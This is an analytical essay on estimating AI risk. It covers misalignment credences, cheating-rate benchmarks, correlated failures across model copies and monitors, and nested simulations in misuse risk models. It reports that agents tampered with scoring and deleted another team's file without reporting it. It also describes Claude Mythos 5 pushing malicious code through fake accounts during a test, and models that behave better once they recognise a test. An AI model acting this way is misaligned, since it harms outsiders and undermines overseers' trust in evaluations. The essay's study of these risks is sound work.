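Suppose an analyst has a 5% credence that a model is misaligned. In a given situation, a misaligned model does harm 20% of the time, and a well-meaning one does harm by mistake 0.1% of the time. The predictive probability of harm is then about 1.1%. One harmful action raises the credence in misalignment to 91% and the probability of harm the next time the situation arises to 18%. Like the tosses of coin B, the actions are independent once D is known, but strongly dependent for an analyst who doesn't know it.

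The small model's q covers a whole year of situations. If a misaligned model gets 200 opportunities in a year to cause a catastrophe, and takes each one with probability 0.35%, then q is 1 − 0.9965²⁰⁰, or about 50%. But q is also 50% for a model that always acts in one kind of situation and never in any other, if that situation arises in half of all years. In that case, all the randomness comes from which situations the model encounters, and running it in other situations would never reveal the danger, as with Young's hidden switch.

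### What a cheating rate estimates

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

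Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. This share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Each figure estimates the average of r(D, x) over the scenarios Gray Swan chose. A model that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario would score 8.0%, and so would a model that always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. The second model would cheat every time for a customer whose work resembles those two scenarios.

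Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. In the notation above, this means that a high r in ordinary situations tends to go with a high r in dangerous ones. That is plausible, but a test that uses only ordinary tasks cannot confirm it.

Instructions alone can change a rate substantially. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions, so an analyst can't assume that a warning lowers r for every D. In Vaid's experiments, 33% of agents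 cheated in the first round, when the shared record was empty, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

The measured cheating rate also depends on how it is scored. In Dreadnode's baseline runs, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore accounts for 37% of the passes and 15% of all the runs, and either figure could reasonably be called the cheating rate. Automated monitors also miss some cheating, which is why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) presents its cheating rates as lower bounds. If a monitor catches 80% of the cheating and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 8% means a true rate of 10%.

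### Replays of an attack

In July 2026, during a hacking test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside the test. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had live internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

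Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident in a simulation. They started from the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued its task while another AI system invented realistic responses to its actions. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, or 225 per model.

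Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay with all 16 clarifications. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, with only about four clarifications it answered more than half the time that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in all but three of 25 replays.

To see how general the problem was, the researchers also wrote 100 new simulated hacking challenges and ran Mythos 5 five times on each. It tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of these runs.

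| Situation | How often Mythos 5 misbehaved |
|---|---|
| Original test with live internet access | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Replay from just before the attack, with 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 runs (100%) |
| The same replay with an explicit ban on attacking | 3 of 25 runs (12%) |
| 100 new simulated challenges | 60% of 500 runs |

None of these is the model's misalignment rate. The new challenges count only attempts to deliver an attack, while the replays also count preparing one. The original runs began at the start of the task, but the replays began with the attack already under way, so they measure the chance of continuing it. For a risk model, the most useful comparison is between the two replays, where an explicit ban reduced the rate far more than 16 pieces of evidence did. With 25 runs, though, the true rate under the ban could be between about 3% and 31%.

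### When a model recognizes a test

The eight models that AISI ran on the new challenges differed greatly in how often they tried to deliver malicious code. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. Mythos 5.1, the next version of Mythos 5, tried in 0.3%, or one run in 300. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Even a result of zero attacks needs interpreting. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Obstacles were also the main reason for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, while the other models' reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or beyond the task. An easier target might therefore raise GPT-5.5's attack rate without any change in its disposition.

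The newer Claude models may also have behaved well because they recognized a test. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5's reasoning mention that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer models' reasoning did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to say how much of the fall in attacks reflects better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the fall.

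A simple formula shows how misleading a test can be. If a model recognizes a share w of its tests, then

rate under test = w × r(D, recognized) + (1 − w) × r(D, unrecognized).

Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. It will misbehave in 1% of tests and, if it never mistakes real work for a test, 10% of the time in real use. Its disposition is the same in both settings, and includes the tendency to behave differently when it recognizes a test.

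By the same formula, if Mythos 5.1 had the same disposition as Mythos 5 and always held back when it recognized a test, it would have had to recognize about 99.5% of the runs to bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%. That share seems too high to be likely, even though a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so some of the improvement is probably real.

Recognition can also raise the measured rate. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it believed the victims were real. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of its runs, and in 89% of them it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. These two totals are consistent with any attack rate from 0% to 100% in the other 11% of runs, which most resemble real use.

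Models sometimes call real situations simulations, so it would be a mistake to discard every run in which a model refers to one. Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as simulated and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found signs of such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

A model that never recognizes a test can still misbehave at different rates in testing and in use, because it gets different opportunities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate search for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access during a hacking test found three incidents. After a fourth came to light, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. The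 rate was about one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first scan and one per 120 million in the second. Most of the extra transcripts probably gave the model little chance to break into anything, so the lower rate isn't evidence of a better disposition.

Testers may also fail to think of the situations that matter. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour round of alignment tests that Anthropic ran before letting its staff use the model widely. The tests found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most worrying behavior, which appeared only during later internal use.

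### Whether "misaligned" has a single true value

The case for treating M as an unknown constant depends on a model being either misaligned or not. AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given, and reliability is a matter of degree. Of the eight models tested in AISI's new challenges, six count as misaligned if one attempted attack on an outsider is enough, four if the threshold is 5% of runs, and only Mythos 5 if it is half of all runs.

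Misbehavior also comes in several kinds. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6% of runs, scored 17.0% on Gray Swan's test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% on its test for dark patterns (manipulating users). There is no obvious way to combine these into a single degree of misalignment.

Mythos 5 is hard to classify even with a precise definition of misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably trying to finish its assigned task, and that this biased its reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it continue. If misalignment means pursuing ends that nobody intended, Mythos 5 may not qualify, because it pursued the intended end by forbidden means, but it clearly qualifies under AISI's definition.

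This objection is a good reason to use the word "misaligned" carefully. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that there is a settled fact, because r(D, x) has a definite value for a given model in a fully specified situation, whether or not anyone calls the model misaligned. An analyst can replace M with a more precise proposition, such as "given the means to copy itself to an outside computer unobserved, this model would do so at least once in 100 opportunities". People can agree on what would make that proposition true even if they disagree about whether such a model is misaligned.

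The analyst can also allow several grades of misalignment. Suppose the analyst has a 70% credence that a model would never do serious harm in some situation, 25% that it would do so 0.1% of the time, and 5% that it would do so 20% of the time. The average rate is just over 1%, and the worst grade contributes 98% of it, so a yes-or-no M that counts only the worst grade would barely change the average. But if the middle grade had a rate of 2%, it would contribute a third of the total, and the analyst would need to include it.

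A yes-or-no variable fits best when the worry is that a model has a hidden aim and will behave well until it has a real chance to achieve that aim. Such a model might rarely cheat on ordinary tasks, so a cheating rate as low as GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be weak evidence against a hidden aim.

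## Adding up risk over many deployments

Suppose an analyst gives an AI system a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a month of use, and a company plans to run it for five years. The analyst could compound the monthly figure to get the five-year risk. If each month has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance of 60 safe months in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so a catastrophe is about 95% likely. The same calculation would cover 60 copies of the system running for one month. But it assumes that the months are independent, and they would not be if the risk came from a disposition that training had already fixed.

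The 5% might instead be a credence that the system has a flaw which causes a catastrophe as soon as anyone runs it. If the system is always safe without the flaw, running 60 copies for five years carries the same 5% risk as running one copy for a month.

A third analyst might think that the system has some constant monthly risk p without knowing what it is. The usual way to express this is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. The member called Beta(1, 19) has the density 19(1 − p)¹⁸ and an average of 1/20, or 5%. Given p, the chance of 60 safe months is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Averaging this over the possible values of p gives

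∫ (1 − p)⁶⁰ × 19(1 − p)¹⁸ dp = 19/79, or about 24%,

so the chance of a catastrophe is about 76%. If the harm is one that can recur, the number of bad months follows a beta-binomial distribution, which *Outperforming Good-Turing* (2018) describes as a binomial distribution whose success probability is itself random.

The three answers differ because lowering p raises the chance of 60 safe months by more than an equal increase in p reduces it. That chance is 100% if p is zero, 4.6% if p is 5%, and 0.2% if p is 10%. An analyst who finds 0% and 10% equally likely should therefore put the chance of five safe years at about 50%, even though the average rate is still 5%. Spreading the possible rates further apart while keeping their average at 5% lowers the five-year risk. The widest such spread puts all the probability on 0% and 100%, as in the case of the settled flaw. Any distribution for a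 constant rate that averages 5% gives a five-year risk between 5% and about 95%.

The gap widens over longer periods. With Beta(1, 19), the chance of n safe months is 19/(19 + n), which is 3% after fifty years. If the months were independent, it would be less than one in ten trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues derived their power law for repeated sampling from the same kind of average.

### What makes risk compound

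Whether uncertainty compounds over months depends on whether the months are independent given what the analyst knows. Calling the uncertainty aleatory or epistemic does not determine whether they are.

Risk from chance doesn't always compound over time. If 5% of random seeds produce a model with a fatal flaw, training uses only one seed, so running the model for five years carries a 5% risk. Risk can also be concentrated at launch, as it often is with new software. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% in the first month and 0.1% in each later month, the five-year risk is about 10%.

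Risk can also accumulate over many uses when the uncertainty comes from ignorance. A fixed model may fail on certain unusual inputs, and its weights determine which ones. Suppose 1% of all possible questions trigger a failure and nobody knows which. A hundred different questions picked at random have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, almost exactly as if each question had an independent 1% chance of failure. Picking one question at random and asking it 100 times carries only a 1% risk, if the model responds the same way every time.

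The failures are only nearly independent, because the 1% may be uncertain. If the share of dangerous questions is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, the risk from 100 questions falls from 63% to 51%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this kind of compounding to forecast deployment risk from a test. If a share F of queries stays below some level of risk, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.99% and 10,000 queries, that is 63%. The formula assumes that queries are independent, which may not be true of real users' queries. The paper's own 7,725 queries are 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. If paraphrases of a dangerous query tend to be dangerous too, the data contain far fewer than 7,725 independent chances of failure.

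### A hidden flaw that rarely shows

Whether a model is misaligned is a settled fact, but a misaligned model may do harm only occasionally, so the risk also depends on repeated chance. Suppose an analyst has a 5% credence that a model is misaligned. If it is, each task has an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm. Otherwise, the model never causes such harm. The average risk per task is 5% × 0.01%, or one in 200,000.

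An analyst who compounds that average treats every task as a new draw from the 5%. The right calculation compounds the risk within each hypothesis and takes the average afterwards:

P(at least one harm in n tasks) = 0.05 × (1 − 0.9999ⁿ).

| Number of tasks | Average taken last (correct) | Average compounded (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48% | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 5.0% | 39% |
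| 1,000,000 | 5.0% | 99% |

The shortcut introduces little error over 1,000 tasks, because even a misaligned model would probably do no harm in so few. It becomes inaccurate once there are enough tasks that a misaligned model would probably do harm. From then on, more tasks add almost nothing to the true risk, which cannot exceed the 5% credence in misalignment.

That ceiling holds only if an aligned model never causes the same harm. Suppose it causes that harm by accident once in ten million tasks. The risk over 100,000 tasks rises only to 5.9%, but over ten million tasks it reaches 65%, with most of that risk coming from accidents. A company that runs a few thousand tasks and one that runs billions may therefore need to worry about different things, even if they use the same model.

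### Many failures at once

Both calculations for 100,000 tasks give an expected 0.5 harmful events. If every task carries its own small risk, that average comes mostly from years with one or two events. If misalignment is a *shared unknown*, an unknown constant that affects many deployments at once, the average comes from a 95% chance of no events and a 5% chance of about ten. The probability of five or more events is 0.02% in the first case and 4.9% in the second. When the unknown is shared, compounding the average risk overstates the chance of at least one harmful event and understates the chance of many.

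The general formula uses the correlation ρ between any two deployments. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail or stay safe together. If n deployments each fail with probability p, the number of failures K has an expected value of np and a variance of

Var(K) = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The table applies this to 100 deployments, each with a 5% chance of failure. In the middle column, all the deployments share one unknown failure rate, which has a Beta(1, 19) distribution.

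| | Independent (ρ = 0) | One unknown rate (ρ ≈ 0.05) | All or none (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 5.2 | 21.8 |
| Chance of at least 1 failure | 99.4% | 84% | 5% |
| Chance of at least 20 failures | about 1 in 10 million | 2.2% | 5% |

A correlation of only 0.05 makes 20 failures some 200,000 times more likely. Adding deployments doesn't remove the effect, because the variance of the share that fails is p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], and only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the number of deployments, n, grows. Ross, So and colleagues use a formula of this form for AI traders in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's behavior that the gap between price and true value did not explain. Averaging over any number of such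 models could remove only about half the variance.

An analyst who cares only about expected harm can ignore correlation if each failure does a fixed amount of damage regardless of the others, because expected harm then depends on np. Correlation matters when the harms interact. One hospital with a faulty scheduling system can send patients elsewhere, but twenty in the same region can't. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, expected damage is about 17 times higher in the last column of the table than in the first.

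Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), prove a related result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* about expected shortfall, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of years. Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of striking in a year and would cost every deployment $100. The expected loss per deployment is $1, but the average in the worst 5% of years is $20, however many deployments there are. If faults were independent across deployments, that average would approach $1 as the number of deployments grew.

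Failures can also spread from one deployment to another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, an attack on one AI agent stays small if each compromised agent passes it on to fewer than one other on average. If each passes it on to two, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing them into ten isolated groups cuts this to 8%, but an attacker who can start in all ten groups can still reach about 80%.

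Shared ignorance also raises the estimated chance that backup systems fail together. Suppose a harmful request must get past two identical filters with the same unknown miss rate, which is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average rate is 1%, and multiplying the two filters' averages implies that one request in 10,000 gets past both. Averaging the squares of the two possible rates gives nearly twice that, even if the filters miss requests independently once the rate is fixed. Nuclear engineers call this a state-of-knowledge correlation, and EPRI, the research institute of the American power industry, addresses it in its guidance on uncertainty. The filters may also have the same blind spots, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely. Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, calls this positive dependence.

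### Copies of one model

Copies of one model have the same weights, so their dispositions are perfectly correlated, though they meet different situations. In 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the update within a week because many users found the model sycophantic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, uses this as an example of how one developer's decision can reach every application built on a model. It estimates that over 80% of deployments depend on three developers.

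Copies of a model may also rely on the same information. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which all the AI traders ran the same model. With ordinary market commentary, these traders brought prices closer to the true value than random traders did. When they all read the same false claims that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so testing it only with sound information would not have revealed the danger.

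A limit on the risk of each deployment can be far too strict or far too loose, depending on what the deployments share. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe from 1,000 deployments. If they fail independently, each may carry a risk of only about 0.001%. If they are copies of one model and the only danger is a flaw that would make them all fail, each may carry a risk of 1%. If independent deployments each carried a 1% risk, at least one catastrophe would be almost certain.

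Even if a regulator knows nothing about the correlation, the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual risks. A limit of 0.001% per deployment is therefore always strict enough for this purpose, but it may rule out deployments that would add almost no risk. It makes more sense to set one limit per model on the credence that it has a dangerous flaw, and a separate limit on the expected number of accidents, which is the rate per task multiplied by the number of tasks.

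Even then, a 1% credence in a shared flaw means a 1% chance that all 1,000 copies fail. Insurers have to plan for that combined loss. According to Trout and colleagues, they currently do this by excluding large failures of AI developers' services and capping coverage at tens of millions of dollars. A regulator could likewise limit how many hospitals or power companies depend on one model, as well as the model's risk.

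### Different models from one developer

A developer's models are separate draws from similar training methods. In the earlier example, there is a 10% chance that the training recipe makes each model misaligned with probability one half, and otherwise it never produces misaligned models. Each model then has a 5% chance of misalignment, and the correlation between any two is about 0.47. The chance that at least one of ten models is misaligned is 10%, compared with 5% if the models were always either all misaligned or all aligned, and 40% if they were independent.

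In this example, the first model accounts for half the total risk and the next nine for the other half. A separate limit on each model would miss the risk added by the later models, while adding up the ten risks would overstate the total as 50%. The limit should apply to the developer's training method and the number of models it produces. If evidence shows that one model is misaligned, the others need to be reassessed before anyone continues to rely on them.

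Using a variety of models increases the risk when a single misaligned model is enough for a catastrophe. Ten unrelated models with a 5% risk each are about eight times as dangerous as ten copies of one. If a catastrophe requires most of them to fail, the copies are much more dangerous. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reach a similarly mixed conclusion about decisions such as hiring and lending. They argue that relying on a single algorithm is less of a problem than critics suppose, although some objections have merit.

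There is little direct evidence on whether models from the same developer tend to share misalignment, but researchers have measured how often models make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33% and 13%. After adjusting for other features such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed only 2 and 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies.

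Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.40 between pairs of Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different developers. Ross and colleagues also found no significant effect of a shared developer once they controlled for capability, though they had only 21 pairs of models. Buying from a second developer may therefore provide less protection than a customer expects.

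### Models trained on similar data

Models from different developers are trained on overlapping data with similar methods, and as they improve, their remaining mistakes seem to become more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found this with a measure that subtracts the agreement two models would reach by chance, given their accuracy. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) also found that models trained on the outputs of the same "teacher" model have more weaknesses in common.

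Hossain and colleagues found an especially high correlation, 0.56, between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A panel of n judges with error correlation ρ provides as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges, or 1.4 for these three. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes.

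Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3% of questions right, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The best single model got 90.5%. Models' errors also overlap in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research, which didn't use the same questions.

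These correlations depend on what the researchers hold fixed. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed some questions to be harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They also proved that any pattern of joint errors can be written as a mixture of independent ones, so a flexible enough statistical model can always explain the correlation away. But if the AI models in a study are all alike, questions that hit their shared blind spots will just look hard, and the analysis may miss a large correlation.

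Hossain and colleagues made a similar adjustment, using weaker models to measure how hard each item was. The correlation between leading models hardly changed on one set of items and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This suggests difficulty doesn't fully explain the correlation, although weaker models may be a poor guide to what the best models find hard.

It makes little difference to the total risk whether two models fail together because a situation is hard or because they share a defect. If they fail in the same 10% of situations, both will fail together 10% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know which situations will arise has to include this correlation.

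None of these studies measured catastrophic failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents built on the same base model may fail together, but finds little evidence so far from deployed systems. It would be rash to assume that a correlation between wrong answers on a law exam also applies to rare attempts at sabotage, and at least as rash to assume that those attempts are uncorrelated, because a mistake about correlation matters most for rare failures.

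Suppose a company uses one developer's model to monitor another's, and a disaster requires both to fail. If each fails 1% of the time, the chance that both do is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

which is 0.01% if they are independent and about 0.5% if the correlation is 0.5. A safety case that multiplies the two rates would then understate the risk by a factor of 50. To keep the joint risk at 0.01% with that correlation, the limit on each system's own failure rate would have to be about 0.02% instead of 1%.

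## How published misuse models treat their inputs

Compounding risk within each hypothesis and then averaging across hypotheses takes one line of arithmetic when the only unknown is a yes-or-no question. A model with a dozen uncertain rates and probabilities needs a computer, and the standard method is a two-loop simulation, like the one Unwin and colleagues ran on the reactor weld.

### The two loops

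The program works through four steps.

1. It draws one value for every unknown constant, such as the attempt rate and the success rate, from the distributions that express the analyst's credences.
2. It keeps those values fixed and simulates thousands of years. In each year it draws the chance events: how many attacks happen, which of them succeed and how much damage each success does.
3. It records a summary of those years, such as the share in which damage reached $1 billion.
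4. It goes back to the first step, draws new constants and repeats the process, usually thousands of times.

The outer loop repeatedly draws values for the constants, and the inner loop simulates years using each set of values. Years within one pass of the outer loop differ because of chance, while the summaries differ between passes because the analyst doesn't know the constants.

Suppose a country's power grid suffers either 0.02 or 0.2 successful attacks a year on average, the analyst considers the two rates equally likely, and each successful attack costs $1 billion. When the outer loop draws the higher rate, about 8,187 of every 10,000 simulated years have no successful attack, 1,637 have one, and 175 have more than one.

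| | Rate of 0.02 a year | Rate of 0.2 a year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual damage | $20 million | $200 million | $110 million |
| Chance of at least $1 billion in damage | 2.0% | 18.1% | 10.1% |
| Chance of at least $2 billion in damage | 0.02% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

Expected annual damage never exceeds $200 million, yet the predictive probability of at least $1 billion in damage is about 10%. Both figures are correct because most years cost nothing and the rest cost $1 billion or more.

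Suppose a simpler program draws only the rate, multiplies it by $1 billion and records the result. It produces a chart with two bars, at $20 million and $200 million. Anyone who mistakes this for a chart of annual damage will conclude that a $1 billion year is impossible.

A program with a single loop can still get the overall probability right. It could draw a rate, simulate one year, and repeat with a new rate. After a million repetitions, about 10% of the simulated years would have at least $1 billion in damage. But the output wouldn't show that the 10% is an average of 2% and 18%.

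The number needed depends on the decision. A government that compares the cost of a defense with the damage it prevents can use the $110 million, if it weighs each lost dollar equally. An insurer that has to pay for a successful attack needs the 10%, because the first claim would exhaust a reserve of $110 million. A regulator that limits the rate itself needs both rates and the credence in each. Murray and colleagues cite an example from American aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. If the limit for grid attacks were one in ten years, the analyst would report a 50% credence that the true rate exceeds it.

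The gap between 2% and 18% matters most when someone could investigate before deciding. Suppose a defense costs $100 million a year and stops every attack. Buying it now gains $10 million a year on average. If a study could first establish the true rate, the government would buy the defense only if the rate were 18%. That gives an even chance of gaining $100 million a year, or $50 million on average, so the study is worth up to the difference of $40 million a year.

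Nested results are easy to misread because they are probabilities about probabilities. In the example, the 95th percentile of expected annual damage is $200 million, but at the higher rate damage would exceed that amount in 18 years out of 100. A reader could easily take the percentile to mean that this would happen in only 5 years out of 100. The weld study also found that percentiles from the outer loop change when somebody relabels an input. A report of such results should therefore say in words whether each percentage refers to years or to the analyst's possible values for the rate.

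### How SaferAI built its nine models

SaferAI published its method together with nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. Its researchers considered hundreds of combinations of attacker, target and attack types, and chose nine that were historically common, realistic, distinct from one another and likely to be affected by AI. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails, through ransomware gangs, to spies working for the most capable states.

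Each model has the four factors reused in the small model, from the number of attackers to the damage per success. The researchers first set a baseline for each factor, which is its value if AI gives attackers no useful help. They took the baselines from incident reports, police and industry figures, and expert reviews. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability.

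The researchers used two benchmarks as proxies for AI ability. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, while BountyBench asks the AI system to detect, exploit or fix 40 real software flaws taken from programs that pay people to report them. For each factor, the researchers picked the benchmark that seemed more relevant and used about five of its tasks, from easy to hard, as levels of ability. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the estimates for phishing rely on guesses about how skill at hacking relates to skill at deceiving people.

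SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a lowest and a highest plausible value for a factor, a best guess, and how confident they were that the true value lay within the range. They then discussed their answers as a group and revised them privately. Because one model could require 50 estimates from each person in each round, the nine experts worked on only one model, in which ransomware gangs attack small companies. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

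The next step turns each estimate into a distribution. Probabilities get a beta distribution. Quantities such as the number of attackers get a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest value *a* to a highest value *b*, with its peak at *m*. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

If an expert's curve for the number of attackers runs from 20 to 200 and peaks at 50, its mean is 70. The researchers treat the best guess as the peak because, they say, experts asked for a central value tend to report the most likely one.

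The simulation handles disagreement among experts by picking one at random in each run and using that person's estimates for every factor. Suppose expert A expects 10 attempts with a 10% chance of success each, and expert B expects 100 attempts with a 40% chance. Each run then gives either 1 or 40 expected successes, with an average of 20.5. If the program picked an expert separately for each factor, it would sometimes combine A's attempts with B's success rate, or the reverse, and the average would drop to 13.75. SaferAI's procedure treats which expert is right as a single unknown that affects every factor. That seems sensible, since an expert who is pessimistic about one effect of AI is often pessimistic about the others.

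### What the nine models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares the baseline with the best AI systems available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the October 2025 systems raised expected annual damage above the baseline, and damage from phishing by amateurs rose by the largest proportion. The hypothetical system raised expected damage considerably further. AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the hypothetical system is probably now the more relevant of the two.

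No single factor drove the increase across the models, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. When the researchers broke down the chance of success by attack step, AI tended to help most with getting into a network, running code there and doing the final damage, but this varied a lot between models. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures and offers them mainly for comparison.

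The human and simulated experts can be compared only on ransomware against small companies. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. After the model multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as high with the human experts' figures. If the same bias affects the eight models that relied on Claude alone, those models understate the effect of AI.

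The human results were also highly skewed. A minority of very high simulated values for expected damage pulled the mean above the 75th percentile. SSHAC warned against reporting the mean alone in this situation.

In two models, one of espionage by states and one of ransomware against large companies, AI as of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools might slow down skilled attackers, but part of the drop came from how they expressed their ignorance. They often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 200 with a peak at 10, so its mean is about 40. A new estimate that runs from 5 to 20 with the same peak has a mean of about 11, so the expected damage falls by almost three quarters even though the most likely value is unchanged.

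### One loop and two aims

Murray and colleagues use a single loop. In each run, the program draws a value for every factor, combines the values by a fixed calculation, and records the expected damage. They write that "all randomness reflects epistemic uncertainty about parameters" and that none of it represents differences in outcome from one run to the next. In a footnote, they list the two-loop version as a possible extension, which they left out to keep the first version simple.

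The instructions for the simulated experts follow the same rule. The experts are told that the chance of success varies with the attacker's skill and the target's defenses, and are asked to estimate the mean over all attempts, with a 90% interval that expresses confidence in the estimate, "not reflecting variance within a population". For one step of the ransomware model, running malicious code on the victim's machines, the baseline has a most likely value of 50% and an interval from 20% to 90%. That interval expresses uncertainty about the average success rate, not differences in success rate between gangs.

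The interval is rough even as a statement of uncertainty. SaferAI tested an expert reviewer by replacing the 50% with 85% and rewriting the reasons to match, after warning him that some figures might be false. He found the new figure a little high and suggested 60%. Murray and colleagues count this as a success because he moved towards the original number, but seeing the 85% may still have raised his estimate.

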